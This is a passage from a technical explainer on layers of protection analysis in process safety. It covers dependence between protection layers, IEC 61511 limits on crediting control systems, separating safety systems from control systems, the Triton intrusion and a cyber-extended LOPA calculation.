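The right side is simpler because "the valve fails and the valve fails" means only that the valve fails. Multiplying the PFDs would instead square the valve's probability. For a valve with a PFD of 0.005, that gives 0.000025, which is 200 times too small.

Expanding the right side gives five minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the accident. The component values in the table add up to the usual PFDs of 0.1 for the alarm and 0.01 for the trip.

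| Minimal cut set, once the gauge has stuck | Probability |
|---|---|
| The shared valve fails | 0.005 |
| The operator does not respond (0.08) and the trip's sensor fails (0.004) | 0.00032 |
| The operator does not respond (0.08) and the logic solver fails (0.001) | 0.00008 |
| The alarm's sensor fails (0.015) and the trip's sensor fails (0.004) | 0.00006 |
| The alarm's sensor fails (0.015) and the logic solver fails (0.001) | 0.000015 |
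| Sum | about 0.0055 |

A gauge that sticks 0.1 times a year would therefore cause 0.00055 overfills a year, more than five times the 0.0001 that multiplication gives. The valve accounts for about 91 per cent of the risk in the table, so retraining the operator or buying a better logic solver would reduce it very little. A separate valve for the trip would bring the combined probability of failure on demand back to about 0.001.

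Adding the cut set probabilities slightly overstates the total because more than one cut set can occur at once. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) uses a tighter upper bound, one minus the product of $(1 - Q_i)$, where $Q_i$ is the probability of each cut set. In its worked example of a safety function with seven cut sets, this gives a failure probability of about 0.000045. The example also gives a failure frequency of about 0.00000002 per hour, but according to the paper, the frequency formula ignores elements shared by several cut sets. Analysts using fault trees still have to check which simplifications their software makes.

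The fault tree can also show when LOPA is too cautious. If the analyst follows LOPA's rule against shared components and credits only one layer, the calculated probability of failure after the gauge sticks is 0.01 with the trip alone, or 0.1 with the alarm alone. Both exceed the fault tree's 0.0055, the second by a factor of 18. AIChE's *Supporting LOPA with Fault Tree Analysis* (2024) describes a similar problem in filling a butane sphere, where the control system, the alarms and the safety instrumented system share one pair of level transmitters. Under LOPA, the shared equipment would get no credit, whereas a fault tree can give it partial credit.

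An event tree can give the same answer if the analyst adjusts the probability at each branch for what has already happened. *Comparing conditional probabilities and statistical independence in layers of protection analysis* (Mott, Kivistik and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this approach. In the tank example, the trip fails in 5.5 per cent of the cases in which the alarm layer has failed, so the second branch needs a probability of 0.055 instead of 0.01. Jahanian's objection that event trees also depend on independence between layers applies to trees with a fixed PFD at each branch, but not to trees with conditional probabilities. Finding those conditional probabilities is difficult and may itself require a fault tree.

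Jahanian's method multiplies probabilities for independent subsystems rather than for the safety functions that share them. The analyst lists every combination of working and failed subsystems (1,024 for a road tunnel with 10 subsystems) and works out which functions still work in each. Jahanian designed the method for systems that limit harm after an accident has begun, such as smoke extraction, where several functions often need the same equipment.

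### The gas-pipeline study

A fault tree can easily model a shared valve, but layers can also fail from a common cause without sharing any component. Jin and Summers (2016), in *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis*, study both problems in a long-distance gas pipeline. They call layers "dependent" if they share a component, and "pseudo-independent" if they have separate components but can fail from a common cause.

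Their method uses a reduced event tree for the course of the incident and a fault tree for each protection layer, and solves them together. This is essential because solving each fault tree separately would give a correct PFD for each layer but lose the information that the same component appears in two trees, and multiplying the PFDs would reproduce the original error. Jin and Summers argue that assuming independence may be too optimistic for partly dependent layers, while ignoring the protection those layers provide is pessimistic.

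A simple calculation shows how large both errors can be for pseudo-independent layers. Suppose that a tank has two automatic trips, each with its own sensor, logic solver and valve and a PFD of 0.01. A tenth of their failures come from causes that disable both, such as calibration with the same faulty instrument. Engineers call this fraction the beta factor, $\beta$. For two devices tested at the same time, the 61508 Association gives

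$$\text{PFD}_{\text{both}} = \frac{\left((1-\beta)\lambda T\right)^2}{3} + \frac{\beta\lambda T}{2}$$

The first term is about 0.0001 and the second is 0.001, so the trips fail together with probability 0.0011. Multiplying their PFDs gives 0.0001, which is 11 times too low. Primatech's rule of crediting only one of the layers affected by a common cause gives 0.01, about nine times too high. A third trip of the same kind would hardly help, because redundancy reduces only the first term, and the second still limits how low the combined probability can go, as a shared valve does.

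The weakness of this calculation is the beta factor. If the fraction were 2 per cent instead of 10, the trips would fail together with probability 0.00033, less than a third as often. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) explains why the data are seldom good enough to establish this fraction. Organizations often record each component's failures separately, without noting which happened together. Any records of joint failures are usually sparse, since several components seldom fail at once. Analysts therefore tend to know a component's overall failure rate well but the shared fraction poorly. A fault tree corrects the arithmetic, but its answer for pseudo-independent layers can be no better than the estimate of that fraction, and it omits any shared cause the analyst has not thought of.

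### Whether cautious inputs absorb the error

One argument for simple multiplication is that LOPA was never meant to be exact. Analysts round PFDs to powers of ten, usually upwards, and the resulting margin may be larger than the error from a little dependence. Some evidence supports this. The 61508 Association says that industrial failure databases tend to be conservative because they often include more than random hardware failures. The CCPS textbook, in AIChE's corrected table, reports PFDs of 0.01 to 0.1 for a basic process control system and uses 0.1.

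Conservative PFDs can make up for small errors from assuming independence. If two layers are assigned PFDs of 0.1 each in the study but their true PFDs are 0.05, the true product is a quarter of the study's figure. That margin more than covers the factor of 4/3 from testing the layers together. It also nearly covers a shared element with a PFD of 0.01, which would make the probability of both layers failing together 0.012, compared with 0.01 in the study.

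With a third layer of the same kind, the study's figure falls to 0.001, while the true probability stays at about 0.01. The third layer barely helps because it adds only unshared parts, and the shared element accounts for most of the true probability. Similarly, for the tank whose alarm and trip share a valve, if the operator, the sensors and the logic solver all failed half as often as the analyst assumed, the joint probability would fall only from 0.0055 to 0.0051, still five times the product of the two layers' PFDs. A more cautious estimate for the shared element would help, but a study that multiplies whole-layer PFDs contains no separate figure for it.

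The input values are not always cautious either. For relief valves, the textbook reports PFDs from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and uses 0.01, so the worst valves in that range are ten times as likely to fail on demand as the screening value implies. The 61508 Association warns that site conditions can raise or lower failure rates by up to a factor of three. A site with corrosive service or poor maintenance may have no margin left even before the analyst considers dependence.

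When the initiating event also disables the layer, as when a stuck gauge disables an alarm that relies on it, adding a margin to the layer's probability of failure on demand (PFD) does not help.

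## When the process control system may be credited as a protection layer

The basic process control system (BPCS) can easily appear several times in one scenario. It consists of control loops, each with a sensor, a controller and a valve that together hold a flow, level or temperature steady. The failure of a loop is a common initiating event. The same system often displays the alarms that operators respond to, and it may also carry interlocks, which act automatically when a reading passes a limit. If analysts credit an alarm and an interlock against the failure of a control loop, all three may depend on one processor, and two of them may share a sensor.

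Giving the control system no credit would avoid the problem but ignore protection that often works. The current edition of IEC 61511-1, published in 2016, allows some credit within the fixed limits below. *BPCS Requirements*, an unofficial compilation on Scribd, reproduces the relevant clauses and the guidance on them from Part 2 of the standard.

### A minimum failure rate

Clause 8.2.2 sets a minimum failure rate of 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour for the whole control function when the control system starts the scenario. Most companies round this to 0.1 a year.

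The limit of 0.00001 dangerous failures per hour comes from the definition of SIL 1. For functions that work continuously, the standard defines SILs by dangerous failures per hour instead of failures on demand, and SIL 1 begins at that rate. An analyst who assumed a lower rate would be claiming SIL 1 performance for a loop that wasn't designed to the standard.

According to the Part 2 guidance on Scribd, a plant needs the standard's management procedures to make systematic failures rare enough for such a claim. Systematic failures come from mistakes in design, programming or maintenance, not random wear. HSE adds that a site may review a minor change to its control system less strictly than a change to a trip. HSE therefore keeps the limit even if the site's own records appear to show a better failure rate.

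Ed Marszal of the consultancy Kenexis, who sits on the committee that develops the standard, says in a podcast that engineers complain about the clause setting this limit more than about any other. He thinks the complaints are justified as far as the hardware goes. At 0.1 failures a year per loop, a small plant with 100 control loops would have 10 dangerous loop failures a year, and few plants have that many. He still defends the limit because people can switch a loop to manual, or modify it, without the formal review that a safety function would receive.

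The limit is only a minimum, and a badly maintained loop may fail more often. HSE expects sites to support the rate they use with their own performance data where they can.

### A factor of 10 for each layer

Clause 9.3.2 limits the risk reduction from any control-system layer to a factor of 10, where SIL 1 begins. A company that wants to claim more than 10 must, under clause 9.3.3, design and manage the control system to the standard. The first edition of IEC 61511-1 (2003) required the factor to be below 10. The change to "10 or less" made the text consistent with LOPA procedures, which according to Marszal had used 10 since the early 1990s.

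The Part 2 guidance calls for a reliability analysis or records of previous use to justify crediting a control system function with the factor of 10. It also calls for a written specification of how the site will test and maintain the function. Anyone who wants to bypass the function, for example by switching it to manual, should first get approval and put another safeguard in place.

Testing is easy to neglect because people tend to assume that they will notice a fault in the control system. They often do notice a fault in a control loop, because the loop is always working, but an interlock may sit idle for years, so its faults can stay hidden. If an interlock's parts suffer hidden failures once in 20 years on average, testing it every four years gives an average PFD of 0.1. With less frequent tests, it no longer qualifies for the factor of 10. Marszal describes companies' documentation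 of such layers as "hit or miss". In January 2025 he was working with an American committee on a standard, ISA 84.91.03, that would require companies to document and test them.

### The number of layers

Clause 9.3.4 allows the control system at most two roles in one scenario, counting the initiating event as one. The analyst may therefore credit two layers that run through the control system, or only one if the control system started the scenario.

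The clause sets a maximum, and clause 9.3.5 sets the condition for reaching it. Each layer must be separate enough from the initiating event and from the other layer to keep the risk reduction claimed for it. The notes list what the analyst may need to check, including processors, input cards, networks, programming tools, operator displays and tools for bypassing functions. Marszal of Kenexis offers a rule of thumb that each function should have its own sensor, input card, output card and final element, so that the two share only the processor. (The cards connect the processor to the sensors and valves.) HSE's guidance for fuel depots illustrates the same arrangement.

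The limit of two layers is newer than the rest of the rules. The first edition required dependent failures to be sufficiently low but did not limit the number of layers, so an analyst who judged the dependence to be low could have credited three or four. HSE published the limit in 2009, and the standard adopted it in 2016. IEC's 2020 technical report on the second edition lists it among the changes.

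The disagreement goes back at least to the 2001 CCPS textbook, which offers two approaches. In Approach A, the analyst assumes that when one control function fails, every other function on the same logic solver fails too. In Approach B, the analyst assumes the fault is probably in a sensor or final element and the logic solver still works, so another function may still count as a protection layer.

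| Source | Control system started the scenario | Something else started it |
|---|---|---|
| CCPS, Approach A | No credit | One layer |
| CCPS, Approach B | Credit possible if the functions share only the logic solver | More than one layer possible, on the same condition |
| IEC 61511-1, first edition (2003) | No fixed number | No fixed number |
| HSE (2009) | At most one layer | At most two layers |
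| IEC 61511-1, second edition (2016) | At most one layer | At most two layers |

HSE considers that Approach A generally meets the standard. It also accepts one layer after a control-system failure, as in Approach B, if that layer is sufficiently independent. The 2016 limits thus permit, but do not require, a restricted form of Approach B.

If a study combines control-system layers with a safety instrumented system, and together they must reduce risk by more than a factor of 10,000, clauses 9.2.5 to 9.2.7 require the company to look for another solution first, such as a change to the process or a safeguard that does not rely on instruments. If the instrumented layers must still provide the full reduction, the company must carry out a quantitative analysis that includes dependency and common-cause failures. If two control-system layers together provide a factor of 100, any trip with a factor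 above 100 takes the total over the threshold.

### Hot-standby controllers

Many control systems have a hot standby, a second controller that takes over if the first one fails. A note to clause 9.3.5 rules out counting the two as separate controllers, one for an alarm and one for an interlock, even if the supplier describes them as redundant. The two controllers share parts, including the backplane, the firmware (the controller's built-in software), the diagnostics and the mechanism that transfers control from one to the other.

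The diagnostics are the main weakness. Marszal explains that the standby takes over only when the diagnostics detect a fault in the first controller. If they miss the fault, the first controller keeps controlling the process. In a redundant safety controller, by contrast, both processors perform every task continuously, and the system compares their results.

Suppose the first controller has a PFD of 0.005 and the diagnostics detect 80 per cent of its dangerous faults. Even with a perfect standby and a perfect transfer, the other 20 per cent would still go undetected, so the PFD falls only to 0.001. Two independent controllers would both fail with a probability of 0.005 × 0.005, or 0.000025. The standby is still worth having because it keeps the plant running through many faults and makes the shared processor more reliable, but the analyst should count the pair as one processor.

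### The fired heater

Marszal's main example is a fired heater, a furnace that heats a liquid as it flows through tubes in the firebox. If the flow stops while the burners are lit, the tubes can overheat and burst. If the tubes contain water, a burst may only damage some equipment. In a refinery hydrocracker, the tubes may contain hydrogen, hydrocarbons and toxic hydrogen sulphide at more than 1,000 pounds per square inch, and a burst could kill people.

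The safety instrumented system therefore trips the heater, shutting off the fuel, when the flow is too low. But a shutdown is expensive, because the operators must purge the firebox and repeat the whole lighting sequence to restart, and the product may be off-specification in the meantime. The tubes can usually survive without flow for some time, ranging from minutes to days, so some companies delay the trip to let the control system act first. When the flow drops, the control system turns the burners down to minimum fire, a flame too small to harm the tubes but large enough to avoid a restart. It also displays an alarm if the tubes get too hot.

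The heater has two control-system functions that might count as protection layers in addition to the trip. The number that count depends on why the flow was lost.

| Cause of the low flow | Tube-temperature alarm | Cut to minimum fire | Largest credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flow control loop fails | Credit possible | No credit, because it uses the loop's flow sensor | Factor of 10 |
| The pump fails, and its only control is a switch in the field | Credit possible | Credit possible | Factor of 100 |
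| A fault in the control system stops the pump | Credit possible | Credit possible | Factor of 10, for one of the two |

If the control loop has failed, clause 9.3.4 allows credit for one layer in the process control system. The cut to minimum fire is a poor choice. The loop may have failed because its flow sensor reads too high, which makes the controller close the valve even though the flow is not excessive. The real flow then falls but the reading does not, so the control system does not turn down the burners. The alarm can still work because it has its own temperature sensors on the tubes.

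A second flow sensor would make the minimum-fire function a better candidate for credit, although Marszal points out that two sensor connections in the same liquid can plug at the same time for the same reason. Even with the second sensor, the analyst could credit only one of the two functions.

If a pump with a simple on-off switch in the field fails, the control system had no part in causing the low flow. The flow sensor is also working, so the analyst may credit both functions. If the control system sets the pump's speed, the analyst has to separate mechanical pump failures from control faults, because only one function may be credited after a control fault.

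The second credit also depends on how the operator responds to the alarm. The control system reaches minimum fire by nearly closing the valve that normally regulates the fuel. If the operator responds by closing the same valve from the control room, a valve jammed open defeats both layers. To meet Marszal's own rule of separate final elements, the operator needs another way to stop the heat, such as a separate shut-off valve in the fuel line. The trip must not use that valve too, or the alarm and the trip will share a final element.

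Suppose the loop and the pump each fail 0.1 times a year, and the company tolerates 0.0001 tube failures a year from each cause. After a loop failure, the alarm reduces the frequency to 0.01 a year, so the trip needs a PFD of 0.01. After a pump failure, the two functions together reduce the frequency to 0.001 a year, so a trip with a PFD of 0.1 is enough. If the analyst wrongly credited both functions against the loop failure, the company might buy a trip with a PFD of 0.1 for the whole heater. Loop failures would then cause 0.001 tube failures a year, ten times the company's limit.

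### The argument for two credits

Marszal says that the committee's members considered it too restrictive to allow the control system only one role in each scenario. Their argument relies on a claim about which parts of a control system fail.

HSE reports from operating experience that most failures of a control function occur in the sensor or the final element. The guidance to the first edition, which the Bureau of Indian Standards (2003) adopted, notes that control systems sometimes have redundant processors but usually have no backup for their sensors and valves. Two functions with separate sensors, cards and final elements therefore do not share the parts most likely to fail. They still share the processor, but if it fails rarely enough, the functions will fail together only slightly more often than two independent layers would.

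Marszal of Kenexis has recommended allowing two credits since the 1990s, based on fault tree analysis. He finds that two functions sharing only a processor can reach the combined risk reduction factor of 100 needed for two credits, but that the shared parts prevent them from reaching the 1,000 needed for three.

The reasoning is sound, but it needs a stronger premise than the one about sensors and valves. The conclusion depends on how often the processor fails, not just on whether other parts fail more often. The podcast gives no figure for this, but the required figure can be calculated. If the processor has a PFD of 0.001, the two functions reach a combined risk reduction factor of 100 as long as the remaining parts of each have a PFD of no more than about 0.095, which is barely better than the 0.1 that the standard already allows. If the processor's PFD is 0.005, the remaining parts need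 to achieve about 0.071. At 0.01, the processor alone accounts for all of the allowed PFD, so no improvement to the sensors or valves will help. Both of Marszal's findings therefore hold if the processor's PFD is between about 0.001 and 0.01.

The condition is harder to meet when the control system starts the scenario, because a processor failure can both cause the low flow and disable the alarm. Suppose that a control loop fails 0.1 times a year, mostly because of the sensor or the valve, and that the processor causes a tenth of those failures. The processor failures place a demand on the trip directly, 0.01 times a year. The alarm works nine times out of ten for the other failures, so they add 0.009. The trip therefore faces 0.019 demands a year, nearly twice the 0.01 in the study. If the processor causes only one loop failure in a hundred, the error falls to 9 per cent.

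The cautious limit in clause 8.2.2 may make up for this. If the loop fails only 0.02 times a year and the processor accounts for a tenth of the failures, the trip receives about 0.004 demands a year, well under the 0.01 in the study. One credit after a loop failure is therefore reasonable for an ordinary loop in good condition, even with a shared processor. A site that does not know its own failure rates cannot rely on this margin.

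### What a hardware fault tree leaves out

The strongest reason for doubt is that two functions with separate hardware can still share software. The same engineers may program both with the same tools, store them in the same database and load them in the same update. One mistake can disable both, and a processor failure rate that covers only random hardware faults does not include such mistakes.

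A few such mistakes can invalidate the claim. A factor of 100 requires that the two functions fail together, from all causes, on no more than 1 per cent of demands. If a bypass or a bad update disables both functions for four days a year, they are already unavailable together for more than 1 per cent of the year. Marszal himself says that plants generally don't put changes to a control loop through formal management of change. He gives this as a reason for the minimum failure rate, but it also weakens the case for a second credit.

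The Part 2 guidance on Scribd permits a second control-system layer only with a further quantitative analysis of the whole control system. Besides the hardware, that analysis should cover at least programming errors, access to the hardware and software, changes, operator interaction and periodic checks. A fault tree that contains only two sensors, two valves and a processor is therefore not enough.

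HSE sets conditions for crediting more than one function. Only trained and competent people should be able to change the program, and security procedures should guard against viruses. Operators need written instructions for responding to a blank screen or frozen workstation during a transfer, and the system needs backup power that lasts long enough for them to act. The heater's functions are less exposed to a single human error than two alarms would be, because the control system cuts the burners to minimum fire automatically.

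The guidance is also stricter than Marszal about sharing a processor. In its example, a flow control loop fails, and the credited function relieves excess pressure by opening a vent valve. The pressure sensor connects to an independent logic solver, so the two functions do not share a processor. The first edition's guidance has essentially the same example, with two controllers. Marszal and HSE would both accept a common logic solver if the analysis supports it.

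Clause 9.3.5 requires enough separation to preserve the claim, and its notes mention the processor as something the assessment can consider. A shared processor is therefore not forbidden, but a company that uses one departs from the guidance's example and should expect to defend its analysis. A company that uses a separate controller does not have to defend a shared processor, but it still has to address the shared programming tools and the people who use them.

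### Companies that allow one credit or none

Some companies avoid the argument by allowing the control system only one credit, or none. The table shows the drawback of these policies for the fired heater. It uses the same figures as before, with each cause occurring 0.1 times a year and a limit of 0.0001 tube failures a year from each cause.

| Company policy | PFD the trip needs if the loop fails | PFD the trip needs if the pump fails |
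|---|---|---|
| The most that IEC 61511-1 allows | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| One role for the control system, counting the cause | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| No credit for the control system | 0.001 | 0.001 |

One trip has to deal with both causes, so it must meet the stricter figure in each row. That figure is 0.01 under the standard's limits, at the strict end of SIL 1, and 0.001 under either of the other policies, at the strict end of SIL 2. Meeting the 0.001 figure requires better hardware and more demanding maintenance for the life of the heater.

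The whole difference comes from the single credit for the alarm after a loop failure. The second credit after a pump failure is the more ambitious claim, but it does not change the result here. If the company credited only the alarm against the pump failure, the trip would need a PFD of 0.01 for that cause, and the loop failure already requires a PFD of 0.01.

The second credit would matter if the pump failed more often. With one failure a year, the trip would need a PFD of 0.01 with both functions credited and 0.001 with only one. An analyst can check this in a few minutes, before starting a detailed study of the control system's software. If the second credit does not change the trip, the company can leave it out of the calculation and still keep the function in service.

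## Separating the safety instrumented system from the control system

A trip has to work when the control system has failed, because a control failure often creates the need for it. The limits on control-system credit stop an analyst from relying too heavily on the basic process control system (BPCS). Other clauses in IEC 61511 are meant to stop the BPCS from disabling the safety instrumented system (SIS).

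### The clauses on separation

Clause 11.2.4 applies to any plant whose control system does not meet IEC 61511, which means nearly every plant. The first edition of IEC 61511-1, from 2003, required designers to keep the control system separate and independent enough not to compromise the integrity of the SIS. The second edition, which Marszal of Kenexis reads out in a later episode of his podcast, applies the same requirement to the design of the SIS instead. This is more realistic because engineers alter control systems often and with little review, so the trip has to work however the control system changes.

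The words "to the extent" give designers considerable latitude. Under the notes to the clause, the two systems may exchange operating information and even share devices, if the designer can show that a control-system failure will not compromise a safety function. Marszal describes this as "backpedaling" from complete separation. He sees virtually no reason to choose the alternative of building the control system to the standard, because operators would then need formal approval for every set-point change.

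Clause 11.2.2 deals with non-safety functions that run inside the SIS. Marszal's example is a fuel valve with switches that report its position. The safety controller compares the position with its last command and raises an alarm if they differ. Because the safety function does not need this alarm, the engineer should arrange the wiring and program so that a fault in the alarm cannot stop the valve from closing. If that is impossible, the alarm's hardware and software must meet the SIL of the most demanding function they could disable. A note in the first edition adds that someone with programming access to the non-safety function must not be able to cause a dangerous failure of the safety function.

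Clause 11.2.9, the broadest, requires the designer to consider every dependence between the SIS and the control system or the other protection layers, but it sets no numerical test. The guidance published with the first edition (IEC, 2003) gives a test for equipment whose failure both starts the scenario and disables the trip. The analyst adds the dangerous failure rate of the shared equipment to the hazard rate from all other sources.

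Suppose that ordinary control faults place 0.1 demands a year on the petrol tank's trip, which has a PFD of 0.01. They cause 0.001 overfills a year. Suppose also that the control system and the trip share software, and that once in 1,000 years a software fault holds the inlet valve open and disables the trip. This fault doubles the overfill frequency by adding another 0.001 overfills a year, even though it will probably never occur during the site's lifetime.

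The clause on common-cause failure (9.5 in 2003, 9.4 in 2016) requires the designer to assess all the layers together, considering their independence, diversity, physical separation and any causes of failure they share with each other or with the control system. The standard gives the example of a process fluid that plugs both a relief valve and the trip's sensor. IEC's guidance recommends a failure modes and effects analysis to find single events that could disable two layers, and warns that such events may dominate the result at SIL 3 and above.

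In the guidance's worked example on diversity, a programmable trip with three sensors, a triplicated logic solver and two valves has a PFD of 0.000305, or a risk reduction factor of about 3,300. IEC rejects the combined factor of more than ten million obtained by multiplying the factors for two such trips, because they would have the same technology, the same specification and the same people programming and maintaining them. IEC considers it more feasible to pair the first trip with a simple relay system whose factor is only about 130. The calculated combined factor is then 430,000, but IEC expects the real figure to be somewhat lower because even these two systems share some causes of failure.

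A drawback of diversity is that technicians make more mistakes with equipment they know less well. The guidance therefore allows separate control and safety equipment of the same type for SIL 1 to SIL 3, provided that the designer has looked for common causes of failure and made them less likely.

### Where the two systems meet

Separate logic solvers are the most visible part of separation, but a control system can also disable a trip through the equipment people use to program, monitor or bypass the trip. The table uses the detailed requirements of the first edition.

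| Shared item | How it could defeat the trip | What the designer or site must do |
|---|---|---|
| Logic solver | A control fault or program change disrupts the safety program | Build everything that can affect a safety function to that function's SIL |
| Network | A failed link blocks or corrupts a signal | Ensure that the SIS can still bring the process to a safe state |
| Engineering workstation | Someone alters the safety program, by accident or on purpose | Control access, and if necessary disconnect the workstation in normal operation |
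| Operator display | Operators see wrong information or change a safety setting | Allow for display failures, and block changes to the safety program from the display |
| Bypass tool | A fault or a mistaken command turns off a safety function | Protect bypass switches with keys or passwords, and alert operators to any bypass |

Most of the traffic consists of readings that the safety controller sends to the operators' screens, which it can do without accepting any instructions in return. Marszal names two commands that routinely go the other way: bypasses, which switch a safety function off for testing or repair, and resets, which allow a restart after a shutdown. An accidental bypass is a dangerous failure of the SIS. If operators select bypasses in the control system, so that a fault there could stop the trip from acting, the first edition treats the control system as safety-related.

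A shared bypass tool can also create a common cause of failure, even when the hardware has none. Marszal gives the example of a single switch that bypasses several devices, which all stay out of service if someone forgets to switch it back.

The standard provides some protection against a failure of the shared parts. Operators must normally have a manual way to operate the valves, such as an emergency stop button, that does not depend on the logic solver. They also need to see any information their safety actions depend on. IEC's guidance allows the control system's screens to show SIS data for information only, and recommends also showing safety-critical information on a display driven by the SIS.

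### Three designs

The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), a guide for companies that buy these systems, describes designs ranging from complete separation to a single shared controller. The table compares three of them.

| | Different makers, no link | Separate controllers on a shared network | One platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic solver | Separate | Separate, often from one maker | Shared, sometimes with separate processors inside |
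| Engineering workstation | Separate | Separate or shared | Usually shared |
| Main defence against shared faults | Different designs and design teams | Physical separation, built-in diversity and access controls | Built-in diversity and logical separation |
| Network security | No path between the systems | Separate security zones possible, with firewalls between them | One security zone for both |
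| Evidence of independence | Largely self-evident | Needs some extra checks | Needs considerably more analysis |

In 2017 the association called safety systems with no link to the control system a legacy concept. Separate controllers on a shared network were increasingly common, while single platforms that handle both control and safety were still rare. Many plants fall between the unlinked and shared-network designs, with controllers from different makers and a simple serial cable that carries the safety system's readings to the control room.

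Suppliers use the word "integrated" for quite different degrees of sharing, so a buyer has to find out exactly which parts the two systems have in common. Thomas Menze of ARC Advisory Group writes in *Functional Safety: Separation or Integration* that plant operators find this hard to do properly without outside help.

#### The case for integration

Much of the appeal of integrating the two systems is practical. A single supplier can provide one set of tools, one set of spare parts and a working link between the systems, whereas a plant with two suppliers must build and maintain that link. Creef argues for separation in *Diversity and Independence with Regard to BPCS and SIS Systems*, but accepts that integration may save money on engineering and training. Integration can also improve safety through better diagnostics. If the control system can read the trip's level sensor, it can compare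 the reading with its own and warn the operator when the two disagree. But this needs only a one-way data link, so it doesn't justify a shared controller.

Some suppliers make stronger claims for integrated systems. In *Providing independent layers of protection with integrated safety systems*, a paper from the manufacturer ABB, Duran and Johnson say that such a system can still act as a completely independent layer.

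The 61508 Association argues that planned diversity from one maker can be better than accidental diversity from two, which is a stronger argument for using a single maker than convenience. A maker that supplies both systems has to address common causes of failure explicitly, for example by using different hardware and software for the safety functions, and an outside body certifies the result. A company that buys from two makers relies on their designs happening to differ, and both may have chosen the same processor chip without the buyer knowing.

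#### The case against it

Creef, who works for the safety-system manufacturer HIMA and so also has a commercial interest, replies that the certificate covers the SIS by itself and includes no analysis of what the SIS shares with the control system. Creef lists several "coupling factors" that a buyer should investigate, including a shared configuration tool, signal database and design team.

The 61508 Association takes a different view of the certificate, but it agrees that having the same people work on both systems is a concern. With one platform, the same engineers may well design, modify and maintain both systems, so the association recommends separate documents, separate test procedures and preferably separate teams. No certificate issued to a supplier can show that a particular site will follow these recommendations. If one engineer misreads a drawing and enters the wrong tank height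 for both the control loop and the trip, both will use the wrong value even if they run on different processors.

Creef also cites a 2015 study by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, which examined maintenance records from six facilities and found that common-cause failures made up a larger share of all failures than a standard handbook had estimated. As Creef acknowledges, the study covered only sensors, valves and similar field devices. It gives good reason to distrust optimistic estimates of common-cause failure, but no direct evidence about integrated controllers.

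Engineers change control programs far more often than safety programs, and on a single platform they make each control change on the machine that also holds the safety program. The association concludes that combining control and safety may have advantages in some circumstances but can require significant extra organisational and technical measures, which would offset part of the saving. Separate controllers with a dedicated safety workstation seem better for most new plants, since operators can still see all the readings on one screen.

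### The Triton attack

In 2017, attackers used malicious software known as Triton to reach the safety controllers of an oil and petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. FireEye, the security company that investigated, reported that December that the attackers already had access to the plant's control system. They then gained remote access to an SIS engineering workstation and tried to reprogram the SIS controllers. Some of the controllers detected a fault and shut the process down, which led the owner to investigate. FireEye believed that the attackers had not intended the shutdown and were working towards the ability to cause physical damage.

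The control system and the SIS had separate controllers, but the same intruders could reach both over the plant's networks. A drawing showing separate logic solvers, sensors and valves would not have revealed this dependence. Buying the controllers from different makers would not have removed it either, because the workstation was a legitimate means of changing the safety program.

The attack also undermines LOPA's probability reasoning, which assumes that a control failure and a trip failure coincide only by chance. An intruder with access to both systems can disable the trip and then upset the process. In that case, the trip's test record does not indicate whether it will work.

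Triton did not cause an accident, and the controllers responded to a fault as designed. The attack therefore shows that intruders can reach both layers, but not how often they will defeat them.

FireEye advised plants to separate safety networks from other networks where feasible, and to keep any workstation that can program safety controllers off all other networks. It also recommended one-way gateways for safety data, and told sites not to leave a controller's physical key in the position that permits programming. Little of this was new in principle, as the 2003 edition had already warned that a site might need to disconnect programming panels during normal operation.

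### Guidance since the attack

The main standard had addressed security before Triton became public. IEC's 2020 technical report lists security risk requirements among the changes that the 2016 edition made to the clause on SIS design. That edition is still current, including its qualified requirement for separation in clause 11.2.4. The 61508 Association refers companies to IEC 62443, a separate series of standards on industrial control system security, for the details of network protection.

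Using two series of standards creates its own difficulty. BSI (2025), the British standards body, writes in a white paper that engineers have often developed safety and security measures separately, with little thought about how the two would coexist, and describes the resulting assumptions and models as "largely incompatible". For example, a security specialist may want to install a software update at once, while a safety engineer may want to leave a tested controller alone until someone shows that the update does not affect the trip.

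### Adding attacks to the LOPA formula

Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi (2020), in *Cyber LOPA*, propose including security in the LOPA calculation. They treat physical failures of the control system and the SIS as independent, but assume that an attacker who has compromised one system can use the link between them to reach the other.

Their example is a chemical reactor that could overflow and kill two or more people. The tolerable frequency is 0.000001 overflows a year. They use an attack tree, a diagram of the steps by which an attack could succeed, to estimate a probability of 0.033 that an attacker compromises the control system directly. They also estimate a probability of 0.28 that an attacker who controls the SIS can then compromise the control system.

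Two more probabilities depend on the design of the SIS. Let $a$ be the probability that a direct attack on the SIS succeeds, and $b$ the probability that an attacker who has compromised the control system can use it to compromise the SIS. With the design values of 0.003 for $a$ and 0.0426 for $b$, the probability that attackers compromise both systems is 0.0023. Multiplying the two systems' separate probabilities of compromise would give 0.00015, about 16 times too low.

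For this reactor, the highest PFD from physical failures that the trip may have is

$$p \le \frac{1 - 148.7a - 7.58b(1-a)}{116.9(1-a) - 7.58b(1-a)}$$

The 1 in the numerator is the whole tolerable frequency, and the next two terms are the shares used up by attacks on the SIS. At the design values, direct attacks use 45 per cent and attacks through the control system use 32 per cent. This leaves 23 per cent for ordinary failures, so the trip has to be much more reliable. The last row of the table applies the same formula to a slightly higher value of $a$.

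| Case | $a$ | $b$ | Risk reduction factor the trip needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LOPA | – | – | 113 |
| Attackers can compromise only the control system | 0 | 0 | 117 |
| Initial design values | 0.003 | 0.0426 | 500 |
| Revised design | 0.004 | 0.03 | about 650 |
| Revised design, with a higher estimate of $a$ | 0.005 | 0.03 | about 3,800 |

Tantawy and colleagues call the difference between 113 and 500 a significant error, but its effect on accident frequency looks smaller. If the company installed a trip with a factor of 113 and the initial attack probabilities were right, the formula gives about 0.0000018 overflows a year, or 1.8 times the limit. Many LOPA inputs are no more accurate than that. The required factor rises so steeply because improving the hardware does not reduce the risk from attacks.

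The steep rise is a serious problem when the attack probabilities are uncertain. Between the last two rows of the table, $a$ changes by only 0.001, but the requirement rises from SIL 2 to SIL 3. If $a$ were a little over 0.0052, no trip would be reliable enough. Tantawy and colleagues recommend choosing a design well away from this boundary, but they acknowledge that researchers have no agreed data on the probability that an attack succeeds. They based their own values on penetration tests and a public database of vulnerabilities, and offer them as an illustration. They also think it is impossible to estimate accurately how often outsiders from all over the world will attack.

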